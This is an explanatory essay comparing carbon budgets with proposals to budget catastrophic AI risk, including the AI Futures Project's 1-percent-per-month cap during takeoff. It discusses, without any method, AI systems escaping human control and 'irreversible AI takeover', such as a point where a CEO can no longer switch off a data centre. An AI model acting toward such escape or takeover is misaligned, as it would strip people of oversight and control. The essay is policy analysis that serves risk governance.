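# The carbon budget as a model for budgeting catastrophic AI risk

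## What a carbon budget and an AI risk budget are

A carbon budget, or more fully a remaining carbon budget, is the total net amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit before global warming passes a chosen limit. CO2 that people remove from the air offsets their emissions. A complete budget gives a starting date, a temperature limit, a probability of staying below that limit, and a quantity of CO2 in billions of tonnes (GtCO2). Britain's Parliament has written national carbon budgets into law, and litigants have argued in court over how to divide the global total. Some writers on AI safety have since asked whether governments could treat the chance of an AI catastrophe the same way, as a total that developers and states may use up but not exceed.

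A carbon budget can be a single total because warming rises roughly in proportion to cumulative CO2 emissions. Climate scientists call this ratio the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). Where and when a tonne is emitted matters little. If 200 GtCO2 remained and the world kept emitting 40 GtCO2 a year, the budget would last five years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, it would last ten. The budget limits total emissions but not their timing, so governments also need a plan for how much to emit each year.

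### Turning risk into something that adds up

Catastrophic AI risk is the probability that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of the ways people worry this could happen: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists getting help with biological weapons, and AI systems escaping human control, which it treats as the more speculative concern. The paper defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the systems that qualify change as the field advances. Its 2024 examples, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, would not qualify now. A frontier developer is a company that builds such systems.

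Probabilities are awkward things to budget, because they do not add. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe every month for ten years does not make 120 percent. The usual way round this is the hazard rate, the chance per month (or year) that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard rates do add. Their sum over time is the cumulative hazard, written H, and the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of the period is

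P = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. Surviving a year means surviving every short interval in it, and the chance of surviving each one is 1 minus the hazard rate times the interval's length. As the intervals shrink, the product of these chances tends to e^(−H), so P is 1 − e^(−H).

At a hazard rate of 1 percent a month, H over a year is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. H and P are nearly equal when they are small, but the gap widens as H grows. Ten years at the same rate gives an H of 1.2 and a P of about 70 percent. A society willing to accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in total has an H of about 0.105 to use, which lasts ten and a half months at 1 percent a month and twice as long at half the rate. Hazard rates for different developers can also be added together, provided that the risk from each is independent of the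 others.

An AI risk budget is a cap on the total probability of AI catastrophe accepted over a stated period and from a stated set of actors. A hazard ceiling is a cap on the hazard rate at each moment. Most of the numbers that safety regulators use are hazard ceilings. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Neither rule limits the total risk. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year at exactly the aviation limit would have one such failure every twenty years on average. If it flew twice as much, it would have one every ten years, even though every aircraft still complied with the rule.

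### Why one model at a time is not enough

AI developers have safety policies, but these mostly address one model at a time. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues looked at three of them: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three relied on capability thresholds. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking, and if the model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further. The policies guide decisions about whether to start a large training run or release a particular model. Koessler and colleagues found that none of the companies had set a clear limit on how much risk it would accept. They partly excused the companies, because risk estimates were so unreliable that they recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk limits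 to help set them.

Companies have since revised these policies, but the gap had not closed by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI defined "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But it set its thresholds separately for each category of risk, and did not explicitly tie them to that definition or to any overall amount of risk.

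Small risks accepted in separate decisions can add up to a much larger one. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. One such increase may be tolerable. But if ten companies each make twenty such decisions, and the increases are separate and simply add, the companies have together accepted an increase of about 2 percent without anyone deciding that the total was acceptable.

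Comparing each model with what is already on the market can make this worse. Under a "marginal risk" test, a developer asks only how much danger its model adds to what exists, and the answer will usually be "not much" if competitors have released something similar. Every developer can pass that test while the total risk rises. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety practices now emerging in frontier AI do not fully match established risk management and may undermine it. Its April edition lists, as one of the unsolved questions, how to keep risk measures "sensitive to ecosystem-level risk accumulation". A shared total is an obvious approach, though it may not work.

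### Budgets for one company and for everyone

The word "budget" already appears in the AI literature, usually for something smaller than a carbon budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer first set a risk tolerance, ideally expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead limit the probability of a described scenario, for example a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer may then "spend" risk up to the tolerance and divide it among capabilities. A company that cares most about coding could allot more risk to the cyberattacks that better coding might enable, which would leave less for other capabilities.

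Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into test scores that trigger specific safeguards. Experts work through a scenario step by step, estimate the probability of each step, and decide which score should trigger which safeguard. In their hypothetical example, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of major economic damage below 1 percent a year. If the developer cannot reach the required safeguard, it must pause development. The whole budget depends on connecting test scores to probabilities in this way, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote is still difficult.

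This budget differs from a carbon budget in two important ways. First, it covers a single developer, whereas all emitters draw on the same carbon budget. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, and they think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Without a regulator, though, they would have each developer set and publish its own. Ten developers with a tolerance of 1 percent a year each would have a combined H of 0.1, or a chance of about 9.5 percent a year, and no company's documents would show that figure. Second, this budget renews, while a carbon budget is a fixed total. A tolerance per year is a rate, so a developer that has used its 1 percent by December gets another 1 percent in January.

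*CENTRY* (2026) describes an even narrower budget, which covers AI risk in general within a single organisation. The budget is the sum of the maximum risks allowed for data, hardware and models. A system is acceptable while its estimated risk stays below that sum, and the organisation updates the estimate as evidence arrives.

The philosopher Toby Ord is at the other extreme. In *The Precipice* (2020), which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length, he argues that humanity should set "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and treat it as a "non-renewable resource". His budget covers every threat to humanity's long-term potential, including AI, and has no end date, so the total risk depends on how the rate changes over time. He calculates that at a steady 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1 percent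 and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is better than 90 percent, however long the future goes on. In the hazard formula, the series 0.01, 0.009, 0.0081, ... sums to 0.1, which gives a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. Total risk can stay within a finite budget over an endless future only if the rate keeps falling or, as the post points out, is already minuscule. Ord divides his budget among generations, but in the passages the post quotes he does not say how much of it an AI company might have.

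### The comparison with climate policy

Writers who compare AI with climate change have mostly not proposed a risk budget. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023), by researchers at Cambridge and Oxford, likens AI to power generation. Total generating capacity stands for how advanced AI is, and carbon emissions stand for "property X", a dangerous trait that some systems have more of than others. Danger arises when both are high. Perfect carbon capture would correspond to solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. But the proposed limits apply to each project's capability and to how much of property X each system has, so they are closer to emission standards for individual power stations than to a carbon budget.

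A 2026 essay in *Resources*, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because its risks are also global, uncertain and possibly irreversible, but its worst outcomes are perhaps years away rather than decades or centuries. The essay uses the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that a small chance of ruin can justify strong policy. It recommends guardrails but does not propose a total budget for AI risk.

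Some proposals would set a true shared total, but of computing power (compute). *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) starts from the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005 and covers emissions that have since fallen by roughly 47 percent. It proposes that a regulator cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period and let developers trade permits, with safer developers needing fewer permits for the same run. Larsen and co-authors' "Plan A", quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), goes further by having countries cap their total production of robots and compute and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder.

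Compute is an attractive unit for a budget because companies already meter and bill it. But Christoph admits that "Compute is not harm", and Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, further removed from it than capabilities are. Companies could stay within a compute cap while the danger per unit of compute rose. The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, has also proposed a limit on risk itself. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

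The most literal version of the comparison is *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, part of Ozzie Gooen's online Delegation Risk Framework. Gooen proposes that policymakers first set an acceptable total of AI risk, then divide it among sectors, organisations and individual systems, allow trading, and tighten the total as safety methods improve. He notes that sensors can measure CO2 while AI risk estimates depend on expert judgement, and that it is less clear whether a given AI risk belongs to the developer, the deployer or the user. Gooen says in *About This Site* that he wrote the framework in a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, that some details may be hallucinated, and that nobody has tested the recommendations in practice. The framework is therefore better evidence that the analogy comes readily to mind than that it holds.

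Put side by side, the two budgets line up like this:

| | Carbon budget | AI risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A temperature, with a stated probability of staying below it | A total probability of catastrophe over a stated period |
| Unit | GtCO2 | Cumulative hazard, H |
| Ledger | Emissions accounts | Assessors' estimates of the hazard rate |
| Path | Emissions that fall over time towards net zero | A hazard ceiling for each month or year |
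| Shares | Countries, then sectors and firms | Countries, then developers |
| Overshoot | Emit too much now and remove CO2 later | Run too much risk now and promise less later |

The analogy may fail in three places. First, emissions are roughly measured, while AI risk is only estimated. Second, CO2 accumulates in the air, but a catastrophe either happens or does not, so a month of danger may have no lasting effect (the 2016 discussion of *Risk contracts*, a scheme for trading risk allowances, raised the possibility that the budget refills when a period passes without a catastrophe). Third, people can at least try to bring the temperature back down, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity.

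## The remaining budget for 1.5 °C and how the number is made

From the start of 2026, the world could emit about 130 GtCO2 and still have an even chance of keeping global warming below 1.5 °C. This figure comes from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), part of a yearly update to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The world emitted about 42 GtCO2 in 2025, and at that rate the budget would last a little more than three years.

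### Why a total exists

CO2 has a total budget because much of what people emit stays in the air for centuries. Most kinds of air pollution have no such budget. Soot, for example, falls out of the air within days or weeks, so a city that wants clean air can limit how much people emit each day without counting last year's emissions.

A budget also requires each tonne of CO2 to cause about the same amount of warming. This holds because two effects roughly cancel. The more CO2 there is in the air, the less extra heat each new tonne traps. But the oceans and land, which currently absorb just over half of what people emit, take up a smaller share of each tonne as emissions mount, so more of it stays in the air. Similarly, after emissions stop, the oceans keep warming, which pushes the surface temperature up, but they also keep absorbing CO2, which pushes it down. The temperature therefore stays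 roughly constant. Climate scientists call any remaining change the zero emissions commitment.

Three papers in *Nature* in 2009 made the case for thinking in terms of cumulative emissions. Damon Matthews and colleagues found that the ratio of warming to cumulative emissions was nearly constant over time and across different concentrations of CO2. Myles Allen and colleagues estimated that a trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 GtCO2, would most likely cause a peak warming of 2 °C. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues estimated that emitting 1,000 GtCO2 in the first half of this century would bring a 25 percent chance of passing 2 °C. Allen and Matthews also co-authored the 2026 update.

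The IPCC's 2021 report put the TCRE at 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, where "likely" means at least a two-in-three chance. Forster and colleagues use the same central estimate, which means 100 GtCO2 adds about 0.045 °C of warming.

### From 1.5 °C to 130 GtCO2

The calculation starts with the temperature limit and subtracts all the warming that future CO2 cannot be allowed to use up. It then converts what is left into tonnes:

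Remaining budget = (limit − past warming − future non-CO2 warming − warming after net zero) ÷ TCRE − emissions since the baseline − feedbacks

"Past warming" is the part that humans caused, averaged over the latest ten years. An average over 2016–2025 describes the middle of that period, the start of 2021, so Forster and colleagues also have to subtract what the world has emitted since then. "Feedbacks" are an allowance for effects that the TCRE does not cover, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost. These are the numbers for 1.5 °C:

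| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Limit | 1.50 °C |
| Human-caused warming, 2016–2025 average | −1.24 °C |
| Future warming from everything other than CO2 | −0.10 °C |
| Warming after net zero (central estimate) | 0 °C |
| Left for CO2 | 0.16 °C |
| Divided by 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2 | about 360 GtCO2 from the start of 2021 |
| Emitted from the start of 2021 to the end of 2025 | −213 GtCO2 |
| Feedbacks | −7 GtCO2 |
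| Remaining from the start of 2026 | about 140 GtCO2 (published: 130) |

The gap between 140 and 130 is probably due to rounding. One hundredth of a degree corresponds to about 22 GtCO2, or half a year of emissions, so small differences in the inputs matter.

The figure for past warming excludes natural swings, so a single year above 1.5 °C does not mean that the budget has run out. In 2024 the observed temperature was 1.52 °C above the pre-industrial level, but a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had pushed it up. In 2025 it was 1.39 °C, of which humans had caused 1.37 °C.

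If humans have caused 1.37 °C of warming, 0.13 °C remains before 1.5 °C. Dividing 0.13 °C by 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2 gives about 290 GtCO2, which is more than twice the published budget because this calculation treats all future warming as if it came from CO2.

Warming from sources other than CO2 explains nearly all of the difference between the two figures, although the dates do not line up perfectly. Human-caused warming rose by 0.13 °C between the start of 2021 and 2025, from 1.24 °C to 1.37 °C. The 213 GtCO2 emitted over roughly that period would account for about 0.096 °C, so the remaining 0.034 °C must have come from other sources. That is a third of the 0.10 °C that Forster and colleagues set aside for non-CO2 warming, which leaves about 0.066 °C still to come. Subtracting this from the 0.13 °C left before warming reaches 1.5 °C gives 0.064 °C for CO2, or about 142 GtCO2. Taking off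 7 GtCO2 for feedbacks leaves 135 GtCO2.

Much of this extra warming comes from cleaner air. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms tiny particles (aerosols) that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Greenhouse gases alone had caused about 1.63 °C of warming by 2025, but other human influences, mainly aerosols, offset 0.26 °C of it. As countries clean up their air, less of the warming is offset. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a policymaker briefing from the same research initiative (IGCC), estimates that the cooling from aerosols weakened by 10 percent between 2024 and 2025.

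The 130 GtCO2 budget therefore depends on emissions of other pollutants. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulphur dioxide by about 80 percent. They estimate that larger or smaller cuts in non-CO2 emissions could move the budget by around 200 GtCO2 in either direction, which is more than the budget itself. If farmers and gas companies cut methane less than assumed, the CO2 budget shrinks.

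Past warming is also uncertain, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C for the 2016–2025 average. The same calculation would give a remaining budget of about −90 GtCO2 if the true figure were 0.1 °C above the best estimate, and about 360 GtCO2 if it were 0.1 °C below.

At current emissions, the world would use up the 130 GtCO2 budget early in 2029, but Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030. The budget would run out first because it already sets aside room for warming that has not happened yet.

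### Emissions and revisions

Scientists keep re-estimating the total carbon budget while the world uses it up, so subtraction alone does not give the remaining budget, as it does for a household that spends £40 of £130 and has £90 left.

The IPCC's 2021 report gave a budget of 500 GtCO2 from the start of 2020 for an even chance of 1.5 °C, as Mercator Ocean, a French ocean-forecasting organisation, notes in its summary of key climate indicators. The 2026 figure is 370 GtCO2 lower. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 of this to emissions from 2020 to 2025. About 100 came from better models of aerosols, which showed that cleaner air would uncover more warming than the IPCC had assumed. A newer set of emissions scenarios took off about 10, and a higher estimate of recent warming took off a few tens more. (These are rounded figures, so they do not sum exactly.)

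Roughly two-thirds of the fall was therefore CO2 that people emitted, and one-third came from corrections to the estimate. If the IPCC's estimate had been right, 250 GtCO2 would have been left at the start of 2026. The corrections removed about 120 GtCO2 of that, nearly three years' worth of emissions.

Corrections can also raise the budget. The 2025 update gave a budget of 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2025. The world emitted about 42 GtCO2 that year, but the budget in the 2026 update, counted from the start of 2026, was still 130 GtCO2. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that estimated human-caused warming rose by less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. At the current pace of 0.27 °C per decade, warming should rise by nearly 0.03 °C a year, but the single-year estimate rose only from 1.36 °C to 1.37 °C. This was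 partly because a new version of a temperature dataset slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

Changes of a few hundredths of a degree in the inputs were enough to offset a year of global emissions. Warming over the latest decade was 1.24 °C in both updates, although the decade had moved forward by a year. The allowance for future non-CO2 warming fell from 0.11 °C to 0.10 °C, which added about 20 GtCO2 to the budget measured from the middle of the decade.

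The Global Carbon Budget, an annual account by another group of scientists of how much CO2 people emit and where it goes, gives a different estimate of the remaining budget. The 2025 edition gave 170 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance of 1.5 °C, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The latest edition gives 150 GtCO2, or less than four years of emissions, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). The article does not give the starting date or the probability, so this figure is only loosely comparable with Forster and colleagues' 130 GtCO2. If the 150 counts from the start of 2027, the gap is wider than it looks, because only about 87 of the 130 GtCO2 would be left by then.

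Carbon budgets are still useful. Every estimate above is small compared with what the world would emit over the coming decades at its current rate, so they all imply rapid cuts. But a government that wrote 130 GtCO2 into a treaty would have to decide what to do when scientists revised the estimate. It could keep the old number, which would be stable but might no longer correspond to 1.5 °C, or update it, which could change its obligations by years' worth of emissions at a time. Governments using an AI risk budget would face the same choice, probably more often, and without an equivalent of the yearly temperature data that climate scientists use to check their estimates.

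### What the 50 percent means

Forster and colleagues publish budgets for several probabilities of staying below 1.5 °C. The last row divides each by 2025 emissions:

| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget from the start of 2026 (GtCO2) | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Years at 42 GtCO2 a year | 8.1 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

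A government that wants a better chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C has to accept a smaller budget. At current emission rates, the budget for an 83 percent chance ran out in September 2026.

The probability reflects scientists' uncertainty about the true TCRE. A 50 percent budget uses the middle estimate, 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2. A 67 percent budget must hold even if the climate is more sensitive, with a TCRE of up to about 0.53. At that value, the 0.16 °C left for CO2 allows about 300 GtCO2 from the start of 2021, and subtracting 220 for emissions and feedbacks leaves 80. With a TCRE of 0.63, the top of the IPCC's likely range, the same calculation gives about 30, which matches the published budget for 83 percent.

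So if the world emits exactly 130 GtCO2 and then stops, whether warming passes 1.5 °C depends mostly on fixed facts that we do not know, rather than on chance. Research can raise the estimated odds of staying below 1.5 °C without any change in emissions. If scientists became confident that the TCRE was close to 0.45, the 67 percent budget would rise towards the 50 percent one.

The quoted odds account for uncertainty about the TCRE but not about warming after net zero or how the climate responds to other pollutants. When Forster and colleagues include these uncertainties, along with feedbacks that models represent poorly, some budgets for low limits and high probabilities become negative. A negative budget means that the world is already committed to passing the limit unless it later removes CO2 from the air.

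People spend probability in an AI risk budget, but in a carbon budget they spend tonnes, and the probability describes how confident scientists are that emitting that many tonnes is compatible with the warming limit.

An AI risk budget also needs that kind of confidence level, which is easy to confuse with the risk total. Suppose a regulator sets the total at 10 percent, a cumulative hazard (H) of about 0.105. Its experts think the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent a month. The budget lasts almost nine years at the lower rate and five and a half months at the higher rate.

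The regulator could copy the carbon budget and require at least a two-in-three chance that H stays below 0.105. It would then have to plan for the higher rate and stop after five and a half months. Alternatively, it could average the probability of catastrophe across the two possible rates and stop when the average reaches 10 percent, after about eleven months. With the same evidence and the same 10 percent limit, the second rule allows about twice as much time. Proposals for an AI risk budget should therefore specify which rule they use, because "less than 10 percent" could mean either. The carbon budget avoids this ambiguity by stating a probability along with the limit, as in "130 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance of 1.5 °C".

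I don't think either rule is obviously right. Averaging makes sense if the 10 percent is meant to include all of the experts' uncertainty. The carbon-style rule is more cautious in this example, but it ignores how high the risk is in the cases it sets aside. If the experts gave the higher rate only a 20 percent chance, a two-in-three standard would let the regulator plan for the lower rate and continue for almost nine years, even if the higher rate were far above 1.9 percent.

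### How much of this is true of AI risk

AI has no equivalent of the TCRE. Companies can count chips, training runs and months of operation, but nobody knows how to convert any of these into a chance of catastrophe, and the conversion is unlikely to be constant. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect whether it comes from a cement works or a car, but a month of running an AI model adds almost nothing to the risk if the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and might add a lot if it can. An AI risk budget therefore has to be in units of risk. These units add up only because of how mathematicians define a hazard rate, so adding them does not show how dangerous any particular activity is.

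Who creates the risk also matters more than who emits the carbon. Tonnes of carbon dioxide from two countries always add, but hazards from two companies add only if they are independent, which they may not be. If two companies each run a 1 percent monthly risk because their models share a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster at both at the same moment, the combined risk is 1 percent, not 2. Competition could have the opposite effect. If each company skips safety tests for fear of losing to the other, closing one would reduce the total risk by more than that company's share.

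Like the carbon budget, an AI risk budget would depend on things outside it. The risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic depends on how well governments can detect outbreaks and make vaccines, and on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. If those defences got worse, the same models would use up more of the budget, much as failing to cut methane shrinks the remaining CO2 budget.

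When net CO2 emissions reach zero, warming roughly stops but the planet stays hot. By contrast, if a company shuts down a dangerous AI model and no one else has a copy, the hazard from that model could fall to zero almost immediately. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), or someone has stolen them, the company cannot switch off every copy. AI could therefore have a large equivalent of the zero emissions commitment, and its size would depend on decisions developers made before they stopped.

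The biggest difference may be timing. Postponing a tonne of CO2 from 2026 to 2036 delays the warming without reducing it, whereas postponing a dangerous training run for ten years could make it much safer if researchers use the time to learn how to check what a model is trying to do. The delay could also make the run more dangerous if chips and expertise spread to people who care less about safety. Hazards still add in any order, so a year with an H of 0.02 followed by a year with 0.01 gives the same total as the reverse. But the size of each hazard depends on when people take the risk, so changing only the timing of AI development could change how much of the budget it uses.

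## The proposal to cap AI companies at one percent risk a month

These difficulties are easier to see in an AI risk budget with actual numbers. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives the example of capping each company at 1 percent existential risk per month. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that became known for a 2025 scenario in which AI development ends badly. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

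The August post is about what the United States could do alone, without the international agreement that Plan A depends on. The group wrote the post in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace" AI development. The researchers call their ideas tentative and less polished than Plan A.

They give the government four options, starting with the easiest. It could order a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. It could require each company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. It could forbid companies to use any model less than about nine months old for AI research. These three options would slow development in the hope that risk will fall too. The fourth, a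 cap on risk itself, is the group's best guess at the ideal system, but it would take longer to prepare and be harder to run well.

### What the assessors would do

The government would appoint several outside organisations as risk assessors and give them the same access to each frontier company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from everything the company planned to do over a set future period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, and the company would have to keep that average below the cap. Because the estimates would include models that only the company's own staff use, the proposal avoids the problem with safety policies that cover one model at a time.

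The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an accident that ends human control. They also have to keep up with companies whose models and methods might change a great deal within the period.

The choice of weights could decide whether a company complies. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for next month at 0.4, 0.8 and 3 percent. With equal weights the average is 1.4 percent, and the company is over the cap. If the government gave the most pessimistic assessor a weight of 10 percent and split the rest equally, the average would be 0.84 percent and the company would comply. The AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which makes it harder for officials to favour one of them, but they could still make the system stricter or looser by choosing different assessors. An average at least includes the pessimists' estimates,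 which a rule like the carbon budget's two-in-three standard might not.

The assessors would also need to agree on what they were estimating. The group's numbers are for "irreversible AI takeover", but a takeover would probably happen in many steps. In a footnote, the researchers suggest some places to draw the line, from an early point when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre to a late one when more than a billion people have died. Early lines are more useful because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time AI crosses a late one, but they are vaguer and may be harder to agree on. The group would like regulators to set several thresholds, for harms ranging from catastrophe to extinction. A 1 percent cap would be much stricter if it applied to an early line, because people might still recover after AI crossed it.

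### Where the 1 percent comes from

The example covers a period that the group calls takeoff. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group imagines assessors who conclude that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible takeover. The assessors think the risk cap could lower that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Assuming three frontier companies, the group arrives at an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each. It stresses that it is highly uncertain about all this and chose the numbers for illustration.

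The post does not show the calculation, but the figures fit if the 40 percent covers all three companies for 18 months, or 54 company-months. A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.51, which divided by 54 is about 0.95 percent per company-month. A hazard of exactly 1 percent per company-month would give an H of 0.54 and a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.54), or about 42 percent.

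The full-speed risk of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39, or about 2.6 percent per company-month, so the cap would require each company to cut its average risk by about 60 percent. If full-speed takeoff were less dangerous than the group assumes, the cap would reduce risk by much less. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the chance of takeover at full speed is about 50 percent, according to the introduction to his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). That works out to 1.3 percent per company-month, and a 1 percent cap would lower the total only from 50 percent to 42 percent.

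But the 18-month figure is for a takeoff without a cap, and the cap is meant to slow companies down when they cannot show that going faster is safe. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If American companies used that year, takeoff would last 30 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) also uses a 30-month limit to model the proposal. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 30 months would create a total risk of about 59 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the cap would have to fall to 0.57 percent a month.

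Extra companies have the same effect as extra months:

| Frontier companies | Length of takeoff | Company-months | Total risk at 1 percent a month each | Monthly cap that keeps the total at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 54 | 42% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 30 months | 90 | 59% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 18 months | 90 | 59% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 30 months | 150 | 78% | 0.34% |

In the last row, every company obeys the cap throughout takeoff, but the total risk is still higher than the 75 percent the group gives for three companies with no cap. These totals assume the companies' risks are independent.

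### Turning the cap into a budget

With a cap per company, the industry's total allowance depends on the number of companies. If two of the three companies merged, the allowance would fall from 3 percent a month to 2, even if the merged company did as much dangerous research as the two had separately. If some researchers left to start a fourth frontier company, the allowance would rise to 4 percent.

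The 1 percent is also an average, and the group expects the actual cap to be higher, because the early months of takeoff may be less dangerous than the later ones. This is sensible, but complying with the cap then no longer guarantees the intended total risk. If each company ran a risk of 0.3 percent a month for the first year, each could run about 2.2 percent a month for the last six months before the total reached 40 percent, so the regulator would set the cap at 2.2 percent. But all three companies would also comply if they ran at 2.2 percent from the start, and the total risk over 18 months would then be about 70 percent, which is close to the risk of having no cap.

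A government that wanted a true budget could fix the total instead. It would start with an H of 0.51 for the whole industry and subtract the companies' combined assessed risk each month. At a combined 3 percent a month, the budget would last 17 months. The number of companies and the length of takeoff would no longer affect the total, but the government would have to be willing to stop development when the budget ran out. The AI Futures Project does not propose this.

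Companies could also meet a monthly cap by going slowly. Suppose all the danger came from the steps to stronger models, and each step carried the same risk however long it took. The three companies could spread their full-speed H of 1.39 over 46 months, staying within 1 percent a month each, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 75 percent. A slower takeoff reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make the later steps safer. The drop from 75 to 40 percent is therefore mostly a guess about how much safety research can achieve in a year or so.

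The total also leaves out any risk before the Automated Coder arrives or after takeoff ends. The group members' median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. A carbon budget starts from a calendar date, but this one would start when experts agreed that AI had reached a milestone, and companies would have an interest in arguing that it had not.

### How the group chose the total

The 1.5 °C limit came from arguments about damage. Small island states, which are especially vulnerable to rising seas, campaigned for it, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement governments promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Scientists could then calculate how much CO2 the limit allowed, regardless of whether countries would stay within that amount.

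The AI Futures Project starts with what is achievable, and suggests that one option is to set the target at the risk level the United States could reach by itself if other countries, such as China, did not regulate adequately. It calls a threshold of 1 percent a month "enormously high" and compares it with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident would permanently disempower humanity and might kill everyone. Even so, the researchers think that companies might find it extremely difficult to get down to 1 percent. For example, companies might need plans for a training run that produced a far more capable model than expected, and managers whom the assessors could trust to follow those plans.

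The target would change with what China does. If China regulated its companies similarly, the United States could respond in kind, and if China sped up, the United States could relax its cap. Under a carbon budget, by contrast, when one country emits more than expected, less remains for everyone else. Under the AI rule, a faster China would add to the world's total risk, and American companies would then be allowed to add more.

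This could still be the right policy. If American companies held back and a less careful Chinese company reached dangerous capabilities first, their restraint might not lower the total risk. But a target that rises when rivals take more risk cannot also limit the world's total. The 54 company-months exclude Chinese companies, and the group admits it is unsure what level of risk is realistic to aim for under a purely domestic policy, because such a policy would not control developers who are behind.

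International cooperation would make a lower total risk possible, but the total would still be high. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of an interview with him. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers the alternatives worse. Keeping the total to 15 percent over 54 company-months would require a cap of 0.3 percent a month. Plan A would last for many years, so the same total would require a far lower monthly cap. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

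### Why the group still prefers a risk cap

The researchers say the compute options are appealing because compute is much easier to count than risk. They accept that a badly run risk cap could be worse than simpler rules, but they think a good one would be better.

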